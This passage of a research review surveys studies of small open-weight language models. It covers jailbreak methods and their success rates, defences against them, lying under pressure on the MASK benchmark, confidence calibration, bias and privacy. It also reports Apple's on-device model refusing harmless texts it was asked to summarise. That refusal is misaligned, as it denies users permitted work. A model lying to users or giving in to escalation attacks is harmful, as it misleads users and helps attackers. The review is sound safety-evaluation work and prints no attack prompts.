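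The main disagreement is about harmful fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that most technical reports on frontier open-weight models contain no such test, so it may seem odd to demand one for a model that runs on a phone.

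For a model this small, the stricter side has the better argument. FAR.AI's toolkit is free and already works on models of this size, and its harmful training set has only 51 examples. It would not replace a full worst-case study like OpenAI's, but it would show how much harmful capability the model has once it stops refusing. Running it on every new generation would also warn a developer early if its small models started to need the expensive tests.

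## How often do small models comply with harmful requests?

Some small models answer almost no plainly worded harmful questions, while others answer three quarters of them. Most refuse much less reliably when someone rewrites the request as a jailbreak. The differences between models seem to depend more on training than on parameter count.

Most researchers report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests or attacks that a judge, usually another language model, counts as successful. Judges differ in whether they count every answer that isn't a refusal or only harmful compliance, where the answer supplies the harmful content, and this difference alone can double or triple the rate.

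### The largest study

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 instruction-tuned models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. They used 70 harmful questions, five in each of 14 risk categories, and put them to every model in twelve ways. One was simply to ask. The others were attacks of three classes:

- five that use the model's internal calculations to find text that makes it comply
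- two that use only the probabilities of its possible outputs
- four that need only a chat window: fixed templates, rewriting by another model, persuasion, and gradual escalation over several turns

The five attacks in the first class are a particular concern for open-weight models, because they require access to the weights.

Averaged over all twelve methods, the attack success rate was above 40% for 36 of the 59 models (61.0%). On the plain questions alone, 22 models (37.3%) gave harmful answers more than half the time.

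The second figure depends heavily on which models were in the sample. Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi, MiniCPM and a DeepSeek-distilled model account for 29 of the 59, and only one of those, Qwen1.5 1.8B, failed on more than half of the plain questions. The other 21 models that failed this often were among the remaining 30, and six of them are successive versions of TinyLlama. Someone who downloads a well-known small model therefore has a lower than 37.3% chance of getting one that fails this often.

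| Model | Plain questions | Gradual escalation | Average of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 12.9% | 31.4% | 20.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 14.3% | 54.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.4% | 47.1% | 29.1% |
| MobiLlama 0.5B | 52.9% | 1.4% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.9% | 44.3% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 24.3% | 38.6% | 50.4% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B v1.0 | 71.4% | 41.4% | 58.8% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 75.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |

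Among the families with several models, Gemma and Phi did best, both averaging about 33%. StableLM did worst at 61%, followed by H2O-Danube at 57%. Even Phi-4-mini gave harmful answers to 10 of the 70 plain questions. With so few questions, the margin of error for a model like this is eight or nine points. The order of the better models could therefore be partly due to chance, but the gap between Phi and StableLM is far too large for chance to explain.

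MobiLlama's 1.4% attack success rate under gradual escalation is not a sign of safety. Wang and colleagues also measured whether answers were relevant to the attacker's goal, and found that the weakest models often lost track of complicated attacks and wrote something unrelated. The same failure to follow attacks may explain why Gemma 3 270M, one of the smallest models tested, has the lowest average success rate of all 59 models; two of the attacks never succeeded on it.

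The harmful answers that weak models give also tend to be of poor quality. The answers counted as successes were often repetitive, most of all those from Dolly, an older model. Two larger models that Wang and colleagues tested for comparison rarely gave repetitive answers. Poor quality limits how much these answers would help a criminal, but a repetitive answer that encourages self-harm can still hurt the person who reads it.

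The models did worst on government decisions, illegal activity, economic harm, political lobbying, harm to children and fraud, where attacks succeeded at least half the time on average. They did best on hate speech, legal opinions and health advice, where attacks succeeded less than 35% of the time. The categories come from model providers' usage policies, so help with political lobbying counts as harmful even where it is legal. Wang and colleagues advise against reading much into small differences between categories, since each has only five questions.

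### Size and training

Within this group of models, Wang and colleagues found almost no relationship between size and average attack success rate, with a correlation of 0.11 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Larger models tended to be more vulnerable to two attacks that depend on the model understanding a long scenario, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.50. One of these attacks succeeded 34.3% of the time on the second-smallest SmolLM2 model and 61.4% of the time on the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

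More capable models seem to resist simple harmful requests better but complicated ones worse. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, gave fewer harmful answers to plain questions (a correlation of −0.71) but were more vulnerable to gradual escalation (0.54). A capable model is better at recognising a harmful question, but also at following an attacker's long argument.

Results for the two larger models don't show clearly how much size matters. StableLM 2 12B gave harmful answers to 18.6% of the plain questions, compared with 75.7% for the 1.6-billion-parameter chat model in its family. But Qwen3 14B gave harmful answers to 20.0%, only slightly less than the 22.9% for Qwen3 4B, and the two Qwen3 models' averages over all twelve methods were almost identical.

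Training made a clearer difference. After the usual training on good responses, some developers add direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of responses to favour the one that people or another model preferred. Three pairs of models show what happened when developers added this stage:

| Model | Plain questions, before DPO | Plain questions, after DPO | Average, before DPO | Average, after DPO |
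|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM 2B | 18.6% | 45.7% | 41.7% | 60.5% |
| H2O-Danube 1.8B | 61.4% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| H2O-Danube2 1.8B | 41.4% | 51.4% | 55.7% | 62.7% |

Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained with DPO often began to refuse and then complied anyway. They suspect that the preference data rewarded helpfulness and included too few cases where refusing was the better response. If so, the problem is the data, and a developer could use DPO to strengthen refusals instead.

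The results for distilled models support the same conclusion. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, trained on the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, had an average attack success rate of 28.9%. Two models of the same size, whose training data included reasoning about safety, averaged 6.7% and 1.6%. This is the best evidence in the study that a model small enough for a phone can learn to resist most of these attacks. The evidence would be stronger if the study had tested the models on harmless questions, because a model that refused everything would also score close to zero.

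Differences in training would explain the large gaps between models of similar size much better than parameter count would. But the evidence doesn't prove that training causes the gaps, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Even models from one family can differ in ways that developers don't disclose.

### Five defences

Wang and colleagues tested all 59 models with four defences that act on the user's input, and three of the more vulnerable models with a fifth defence that changes the model itself.

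| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Rejects input containing stretches of improbable text | Almost stops attacks that add unnatural text; no effect on fluent rewriting or persuasion |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | A small guard model checks the request | Roughly halves the success of most attacks; reduces one by only 2% |
| Retokenisation | Splits the input into unusual word-pieces | Brings most attacks down to around 20%, but can make the model misread ordinary requests |
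| Self-Reminder | Adds instructions to answer responsibly | Reduces success by 16% at most; hardly helps the weakest families |
| Adversarial training | Trains the model further on attacks | Cuts the average from 58% to 10%; almost no effect on gradual escalation |

Retokenisation works partly by confusing the model. In one example, a model misread "identity theft" and gave a harmless but irrelevant answer. The same mistake would frustrate someone asking how to protect themselves from identity theft.

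For most app makers, the guard model is probably the most practical of the five, since it doesn't require retraining the main model and takes up only about 0.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter. But it would still let through about half of the successful attacks.

An earlier study, *Behind the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025), reported much better results for guard models. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard cut the success rates of two attacks on four small models from between 20% and 80% to 2% or less. That guard is at least twice the size of any small model in the study, so it would be hard to fit beside one on a phone. Yi and colleagues also used the same guard to judge whether attacks had succeeded, so a kind of harm it didn't recognise could get past it and also go uncounted.

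### Plain questions and jailbreaks in the earlier study

Yi and colleagues tested 13 small models and three larger ones, first with plain questions from five datasets and then with five kinds of jailbreak. Most of the well-known models did well on the plain questions. Qwen2.5 3B gave harmful answers to only 0.8% of them on average, and Llama 3.2 1B to 2.0%. TinyLlama did badly on these too, at 63.8%.

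A low compliance rate on plain harmful questions did not reliably predict a low rate under jailbreaks. Qwen2.5 3B had the lowest rate on plain questions but the highest under jailbreaks, at 50.4%. Llama 3.2 1B's rate rose to only 7.4% under jailbreaks.

Yi and colleagues conclude that security generally declines as models get smaller, but their figures only partly support this. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rate of compliance with plain harmful questions falls as models get larger, from 7.9% to 1.3% to 0.8%, while the rate under jailbreaks rises from 34.3% to 41.9% to 50.4%. Llama 3.2 1B also resisted jailbreaks better than Llama 3.2 3B and the older Llama 3 8B. Wang and colleagues found much the same pattern, with more capable models resisting simple requests better but elaborate ones worse.

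### Longer conversations

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a study from the networking and security company Cisco, tested eight open-weight models and compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation. Only one of the models, Gemma 3 1B, is small by this report's definition.

In the single-message test, each model received 1,024 prompts. In the conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo played the attacker for five to ten turns, adapting each new message to the target model's last answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether the attack had worked.

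| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |

Chang and colleagues say that conversations get models to comply with harmful requests two to ten times as often as single messages do, but for Gemma 3 1B the ratio is only 1.7. Gemma had the lowest compliance rate in conversations of all eight models, which the researchers attribute to Google's emphasis on alignment.

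That may be part of the reason, but Gemma 3 1B is also by far the smallest model they tested, and it may simply have followed the conversations less well. Wang and colleagues' relevance scores make this explanation plausible. To distinguish between the two explanations, Cisco would have to report how often Gemma refused and how often it went off topic. Cisco also sells protection against these attacks, so it has a commercial interest in high success rates, although this gives it no obvious reason to favour Gemma.

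Testing a model with single messages can badly underestimate its risk in a chat app. An attacker running a model on their own laptop can continue the conversation for as long as they like.

### Tests of antisemitic and dangerous content

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, rated Gemma very differently in *The Safety Divide*. Its researchers put ten prompts to 17 open models, ten times each, and combined refusals, evasive wording and harmful content into a "guardrail score" out of 100. Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest score in the main ranking, 84, and Gemma 3 had the lowest, 57.

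A prompt about untraceable guns and silencers produced harmful content 68% of the time. A request for the addresses of a city's synagogues and the nearest gun shops did so 44% of the time, although most of the addresses were wrong. A request for Holocaust denial succeeded 14% of the time.

However, the scoring is too crude to support a ranking. A program searched the answers for words such as "weapon", "suicide" and "racist", so a sensible warning about weapons might count as harmful unless a human reviewer caught the mistake. Phrases such as "for educational purposes only" counted as evasion. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 99 by refusing nearly everything, and ADL left it out of most of the results. GPT-5 scored 75, below Phi-4 and well below the older GPT-4o.

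ADL calls the work an exploratory case study and acknowledges that it can misread context. Its results on individual prompts are still useful for seeing how some popular open models handle requests that a general test might not include, but they don't show that Gemma is less safe than Phi overall.

### Models controlling a hospital robot

The clearest evidence that model size matters comes from a simulated hospital room. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) had 72 models control a simulated robot and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another patient's medicine. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

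The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. It is unclear from these figures how much of the gap comes from size, because the developers of proprietary models mostly don't publish parameter counts. Age may also contribute. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older proprietary model, had a violation rate of 93.3%, as high as the rates of the worst open-weight models.

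Nakao and Takemoto therefore analysed size and release date together for 45 open-weight models. At a given release date, a model one standard deviation larger on a logarithmic scale had a violation rate about 10.5 points lower, and at a given size, a model one standard deviation newer had a rate about 13 points lower.

This is compatible with the weak link with size that Wang and colleagues found. Their small models differ in size by a factor of 37, while Nakao and Takemoto's open models range from 0.6 billion to 685 billion parameters, a factor of more than 1,000. The robot also received direct instructions rather than jailbreaks, and ability seems to help models most in refusing direct requests. These results suggest that a much larger model usually refuses more reliably, but that a 4-billion-parameter model won't necessarily refuse more reliably than a 1-billion-parameter one. Even some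 Llama models with 70 billion parameters had high violation rates.

Gemma 3 1B and Phi-4-mini did well elsewhere, but both were among the 17 models with violation rates above 80%. Adding a Self-Reminder lowered the average violation rate for those 17 from 90.1% to 84.6%, but slightly raised it for these two.

Llama 3.2 3B had a violation rate above 60% on harmful instructions, even though it refused 57% of the harmless instructions in a matching test, more than any other model.

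### Four generations of Gemma

A newer version of a model is not always safer. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Subhadip Mitra compared one model from each generation of Gemma. A program repeatedly varied its attacks on each model and kept the best one for every combination of strategy, disguise and type of harm. The main success rate is the share of these attacks that got a harmful answer, so it measures resistance to attacks tailored to that model. Mitra also sent each model 400 harmful requests without this search.

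| Result | Gemma 1 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored attacks: harmful answer | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Tailored attacks: any answer except a refusal | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Requests without the search: harmful answer | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation, tailored attacks | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Harassment, tailored attacks | 5.6% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 1.9% |

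Gemma 3 did worst on all three overall measures. Mitra ran the search three times on each model, and every run on Gemma 3 gave a higher rate than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. Three runs are too few for a statistically significant result, and Mitra doesn't claim one. Gemma 3 was the first Gemma generation to accept images, and Mitra suggests this change may have disrupted its safety training. Gemma 4 also accepts images, so accepting images doesn't necessarily make a model less safe.

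Mitra's results partly support Google DeepMind's claim of major improvements in every category. Gemma 4 did better than Gemma 3 overall and in six of Mitra's seven categories. In the seventh, copyright, the rate rose from 15.7% to 25.0% because of a single unusual run.

Attacks that asked for misinformation succeeded about three times as often on Gemma 4 as on Gemma 2. This doesn't refute Google's claim, because neither misinformation nor copyright is among the five kinds of content listed in its model card. Harassment is on that list, but attacks that asked for it succeeded so rarely in every generation that Mitra's test could hardly detect a major improvement.

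The results also don't directly measure Gemma 4 E2B, because Mitra tested only the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. The model tested was larger in each generation, so part of the improvement in Gemma 4 could come from size.

Wang and colleagues' results for older Gemmas suggest that small versions may not follow the same pattern as large ones. The average attack success rate was 38.4% for Gemma 2 2B and 38.8% for Gemma 3 1B, without the sharp rise that Mitra found. The rate on plain questions doubled from 11.4% to 22.9%, but that is a difference of only eight questions.

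Compliance also varies by language. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B directly answered between 1.7% and 24.5% of harmful requests in each language, with the highest rate in Igbo. Small models can look safer than they are because they don't understand the question. When Qwen2.5 3B responded to harmful requests in Lao without using a tool, only 22.2% of its responses were refusals. Nearly all the rest were misunderstandings, failed answers or replies that avoided the language.

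### Why rates from different studies can't be ranked

The same model can look safe in one study and dangerous in another:

| Model | Wang and colleagues, plain questions | Yi and colleagues, plain questions | Chang and colleagues, single-message attacks | Nakao and Takemoto, robot instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.4% | 2.0% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 14.3% | 0.8% | – | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.9% | – | 15.3% | Above 80% |
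| Phi-4-mini | 14.3% | – | – | Above 80% |

In *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), a study of automatic judges, Phi-4-mini also refused 98 of 100 plain harmful requests. Tests of this model have therefore produced failure rates of 2%, 14% and more than 80%.

Part of the difference comes from the requests. A model may more easily recognise that a question about making a bomb is harmful than one about political lobbying or an instruction to adjust a medical device. The task also matters. The models Nakao and Takemoto tested had to reply with commands in a fixed format, and safety training may carry over poorly from ordinary conversation to that kind of task.

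Attack success rates also depend on how hard the attacker tries. Mitra's program searched for the best attack on each model, while Cisco's single-message test sent prompts chosen in advance. Two teams can get different results even with the same method. Gradual escalation succeeded on Gemma 3 1B 44.3% of the time for Wang and colleagues and 23.9% of the time for Cisco.

The judges differ too, and they make mistakes. When people checked the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model for *Escaping Alignment* (2026), they agreed with 79% of one judge's verdicts that an answer was harmful, but only 14% of another's.

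Comparisons within one study are much more reliable, because every model is tested on the same questions and scored by the same judge. The broad ranking of models is also fairly consistent between studies. In both Wang and Yi, TinyLlama did badly on plain questions and Phi-3 did well. But a developer can't show that its new model is safer than Llama 3.2 1B by running its own test and comparing the result with someone else's published rate.

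### Current models without an outside result

Most of the small models in these studies are at least one generation old. The newest models Wang and colleagues tested are from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. None of the studies reports results for MiniCPM5-2B, LFM3-1.7B or the phone version of Bonsai 27B. Nakao and Takemoto tested models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, but only as robot controllers, so their results reveal little about how a phone-sized version would answer an ordinary harmful question.

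Newer models may well be safer, since Nakao and Takemoto found lower violation rates on average in more recent releases, but there are exceptions. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a new Tamil-language model whose developers call its refusals unreliable. When asked how to turn off an office laptop's security logs in order to take files, the model complied, though the menu steps it listed don't exist. An earlier version had failed on the same request, even though its training data included 47 examples of refusing it.

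## How truthful, calibrated, fair and private are small models?

Small models give many wrong answers, usually with near-total confidence. Their honesty and bias scores are harder to interpret, because a model with poor comprehension can look honest or fair by accident. Researchers have published much less on whether small models leak private data or work equally well in every language.

### Lying and being wrong

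*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for lying by comparing a model's answer with the one the same model gives when it has no reason to mislead. A test of knowledge would instead compare the answer with the facts. The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each centred on a simple fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

The researchers ask about the fact several times in neutral terms and treat consistent answers as the model's belief. They then give the model a task where a falsehood would be useful, such as drafting a press statement. A model that gives a rate of 11.4% when asked neutrally but writes "below 5%" in the press statement has lied, whereas one that gives the same wrong rate of 3% both times is being honest.

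In *DeepSight*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran MASK and two other honesty tests on 14 models in February. Higher scores mean more honest behaviour.

| Test | Open models up to 30 billion parameters | Larger open models |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| DeceptionBench | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| BeHonest | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers trade honesty for efficiency. But the four models they call small have between 8 and 30 billion parameters, above the usual limit of about 5 billion. The gap on MASK comes mostly from one large model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Without it, the larger models average 0.43, and Qwen2.5 72B scores below three of the four smaller models. The BeHonest gap depends much less on any single model.

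Ren and colleagues did test models small enough for a phone, and got the opposite result:

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no consistent belief | Belief was accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 15.9% | 15.4% | 68.7% | 20.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30.7% | 33.8% | 35.5% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.2% | 49.2% | 27.6% | 66.0% |

The smallest models lied least, but this is weak evidence of honesty, since a model without a consistent belief has no belief to contradict. Among cases where a model was clearly honest or clearly lying, the two smallest models lied about half the time and Qwen2.5 72B about two thirds of the time. A model whose statements under pressure were random would also score roughly half on yes-or-no facts.

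When Ren and colleagues left out cases where the model held no belief, models trained with more computation still lied more often, but the link between computation and lying was weaker. It disappeared on a stricter measure, which counts a lie if the model lies in any of ten attempts. So it is unclear whether small models are more or less honest than large ones.

### Confidence that never drops

If only 40 of the 100 answers that a model gives with 80% confidence are right, instead of about 80, its confidence is 40 points too high. Researchers usually sort the answers into bands by confidence and average the gaps:

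calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band × gap between average confidence and accuracy)

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven open-weight models on school science questions and on TruthfulQA, whose wrong options are common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Each model had to choose an answer and state its confidence as a number up to 100. All the models were quantised and ran on a laptop, which is close to how people use them.

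| Model | Right on TruthfulQA | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 22.4% | 63.1 points |
| Gemma 3 1B | 23.7% | 67.5 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.2% | 54.1 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.6% | 42.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.0% | 38.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.5% | 12.9 points |

The two smallest models in the table did slightly worse than random guessing, which would get about 26% right. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. Larger models were better calibrated only because they were right more often, while their confidence hardly changed.

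An app maker can correct a model's average confidence. Shen used 200 questions with known answers to fit a formula that converts stated confidence into a realistic figure. This cut Gemma 3 1B's calibration error on the science questions from 68.7 points to 3.0. But the model was right only 25.5% of the time, so the corrected figure is around 25% for nearly every answer. That figure is accurate, but it doesn't help a user tell which answers are right.

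A model's confidence is useful only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Models under 2 billion parameters scored close to 0.5. Shen then looked for confidence cut-offs above which fewer than 20% of answers would be wrong, with a statistical guarantee. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had such a cut-off, all with Qwen2.5 models of 7 or 14 billion parameters.

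With open weights, an app can read the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer instead of asking how confident it is. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared the two methods on MMLU-Pro. Using probabilities rather than stated confidence reduced calibration error much more for Llama 3.2 3B (from 62.5 points to 8.5) than for Gemma 3 4B (from 78.3 to 49.7). *CaliDist* (2026) reports that a correction based on how well a model's answers withstand distraction cut Gemma 3 4B's average error from 35.1 points to 4.4 on seven classification tests.

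Frontier models are also overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them, and several scored worse than a guesser who picks at random and reports the true odds of being right. But overconfidence does more damage in a small model because more of its answers are wrong.

### An audit of Apple's on-device model

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, August 2026) examined these errors in Apple's general on-device language model, which has about 3 billion parameters and is already built into consumer devices. The model is not open-weight. App makers can send it requests through Apple's software, but they cannot download its weights or read its internal probabilities. The researchers compared it with three open-weight models of similar size.

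The main tests used 2,900 factual questions, 110 questions with a false premise and 310 texts to summarise, such as emails and news. A false-premise question might ask for the population of a city that doesn't exist, and a good answer points out the mistake. "Confident" means a stated confidence of at least 80%.

| Result | Apple | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions: wrong and confident | 67.9% | 66.0% | 35.7% | 54.3% |
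| False premises: confident invented answer | 69.1% | 26.4% | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| Harmless texts it refused to summarise | 18.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Summaries faithful to the text | 86.2% | 81.3% | 74.3% | 68.1% |

The stated confidence of Apple's model averaged 98.8% on the factual questions and was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The model did best at faithful summaries but refused nearly one in five harmless texts. Apple's more permissive setting changed the outcome for only one text.

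The comparison with the other three models is less reliable than the results for Apple's model alone. The open-weight models ran on a hosted service, which may explain some of the difference. The researchers also did not record which version of Apple's software they tested, and an update may have changed the model since.

To see whether anything could warn a user of an error, Pandey and colleagues then gave a classifier fifteen visible features of each confident answer, including its length, readability, hedging and stated confidence. For Apple's model, the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55. The figure for Gemma was slightly lower, at 0.54, although Pandey and colleagues write that the errors of Apple's model are the hardest to spot.

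Signals that an app could compute from a single answer did little better:

| Signal | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Balance of hedging and checking in the reasoning | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Both combined | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Length of the answer | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement between five answers | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The last method is to ask the same question five times and withhold the answer if the replies disagree. On 76 false-premise questions, it cut the rate of confidently invented answers from 75.0% to 2.6%. On 103 factual questions, the published percentages imply that wrong answers fell from 59 to 5, but right answers also fell from 44 to 24. The app would therefore decline almost three quarters of these questions. It would also do about five times the work for each question, and it still couldn't catch a mistake that the model makes every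 time.

That tradeoff may be worthwhile for a health app, but most users would probably find it very frustrating for casual questions. Developers who build apps on open-weight models can use the same method, since it needs no special access.

### Bias

Most recent studies of bias in small models use BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about groups defined by age, race, religion and similar traits. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) gives the example of a man and a woman at an engineering event. If the text doesn't say which of them is the engineer, the right answer is "unknown", and choosing the man may reflect a stereotype. If the text says the woman is the engineer, "unknown" is wrong.

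Accuracy on BBQ rises steeply with model size. Qwen3 0.6B scored 49.1% and Qwen3 4B scored 85.6%, while Gemma 3 1B scored 39.4% and Gemma 3 4B scored 72.1%. SmolLM2 135M scored 32.3%, about what guessing among three options would produce. But Paxton and colleagues found no simple relationship between size and bias.

A low bias score can also mean very little. When the text contains the answer, the usual formula is

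bias score = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ answers that name a person) − 1

A model that always follows the stereotype scores 1, or 100%. A model that picks a person at random follows the stereotype half the time, so it scores 0, the same as a perfectly fair model.

Manduru and Domeniconi (2025), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, found this problem in real models. All nine they tested, with 0.5 to 5 billion parameters, had bias scores within about 15 points of zero. The Qwen2.5 models were closest to zero, but their F1, a measure of accuracy, was only about 16% on ambiguous text. The researchers call this "vacuous neutrality". Only Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-4-mini combined low bias with good answers throughout. Gemma 3 1B leaned towards stereotypes about physical appearance by 12 to 14 points.

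*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a broader measure of fairness, averaging tests of disparagement, stereotypes and preferences in subjective choices. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 scored lower on it. Qwen2.5 scored 71.8% at 1.5 billion parameters, 30.0% at 3 billion and 28.3% at 7 billion, while Llama 3.2 fell from 70.8% at 1 billion to 43.3% at 3 billion. Low ability can't easily explain these drops, because the larger models are more able. The average doesn't show which of the three tests caused them, and it could be one that rewards a model for having no opinion.

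BBQ's categories are also largely American. A good score is limited evidence that an app will treat users fairly in India, where caste may matter more than the categories in the test.

### Privacy

Some privacy tests check how a model responds when a request involves personal information, such as a colleague's home address. On such tests, Lin and colleagues report scores of about 60% for both Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, about 41% for the Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and 27.6% for Qwen2.5 0.5B. Above 0.5 billion parameters, the model family seems to matter more than the parameter count.

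Other tests check whether a model reveals personal data from its training text. A tester might supply the start of an email from that text and see whether the model completes the sender's phone number correctly. Smaller models should leak less because they store fewer facts, and *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) cites earlier research in which leakage grew with model size.

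*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) provides the most direct recent privacy result for very small models. Models with 170 and 629 million parameters revealed no phone numbers and very few email addresses, although a separate check confirmed that they had learned from the relevant email collection. The result may not carry over to ordinary chat models, because these are diffusion models, which generate text differently.

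Some apparent leaks of personal information are guesses. A model given the name Jane Smith and a company's web domain can work out a likely email address without having seen it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) re-examined reported leaks in 32 languages and concluded that hints in the prompt explained most of them better than memorization did.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much personal information popular chat models under 5 billion parameters reveal from their training data. The question matters most for versions fine-tuned on private records, such as patient notes.

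### Languages other than English

The bias studies above and Shen's calibration tests used English questions. Most multilingual evidence concerns harmful answers, often from models somewhat too large to count as small. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English. It gave 35 unsafe answers (9.3%) to 375 versions of the same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. With only 75 English requests, the true English rate could be as high as 4%, which is still well below 9.3%.

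*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives Llama 3 8B a safety score of 0.61 in English and 0.53 across four languages including English, which implies an average of about 0.50 in the other three. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got 1.00 on both scores. Llama 3 8B is the smallest model in that comparison, but several much larger models also did worse outside English.

One explanation is that safety training in English transfers only partly to other languages. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) looked for the neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*. The neurons for English overlapped less with those for languages with little training data than with those for widely used languages. Strengthening the English neurons reduced harmful answers in several languages, though by very different amounts.

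The kind of confusion that made Qwen2.5 3B look safer in Lao also appears in African languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 switched languages when replying to requests in Hausa and Twi, and that several models repeated requests in Amharic.

For health apps, *CLINIC* (2025) is a more relevant test. It covers 15 languages and evaluates models including Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini. Its questions test whether a model invents medical facts, repeats a patient's misconceptions or admits uncertainty. There is little comparable work on calibration, bias and privacy in small models in languages other than English.

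### Low ability or a different fault?

Low ability explains many of the wrong answers, since accuracy rises with size within each model family, but it doesn't explain the overconfidence. A weak model that is right 30% of the time would be well calibrated if it reported 30% confidence, yet the models Shen tested reported 80% or more at every size. Size doesn't explain the false-premise results either, because Ministral 3B gave confident, invented answers about a tenth as often as Apple's model of similar size. Training, or the way each model was run, is a more likely cause.

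Honesty, bias and safety in other languages need a control question for each test item:

| Bad result | Control | If ability or guessing is the cause | If the fault is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement under pressure | Ask about the same fact neutrally, several times | The answers are wrong or inconsistent | The model gives the right answer consistently |
| Stereotyped answer | State the facts, and vary whether they fit the stereotype | Errors are equally common either way | Errors are more common when the facts contradict the stereotype |
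| Harmful answer in Swahili | Ask harmless questions in Swahili | The model misunderstands those too | The model answers those well |
| Leaked email address | Remove the name and domain from the prompt | The address no longer appears | The address still appears |

Researchers already use some of these controls. MASK includes the neutral questions, and Manduru and Domeniconi compare accuracy on BBQ questions where the correct answer fits the stereotype with accuracy on those where it doesn't. Paxton and colleagues also remove the "unknown" option, since choosing it can hide a model's preference.

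A stronger study would compare models of different sizes only on facts they all know. It could ask Qwen2.5 0.5B, 3B and 72B about every fact in MASK and keep those that all three consistently get right. If the smallest model still lied more often about those facts, lack of knowledge could not be the reason. The smallest model's accuracy on MASK suggests that at most about 300 of the 1,500 examples would remain, which is enough to detect a large difference but not a small one.

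## Do test results survive compression and fine-tuning?

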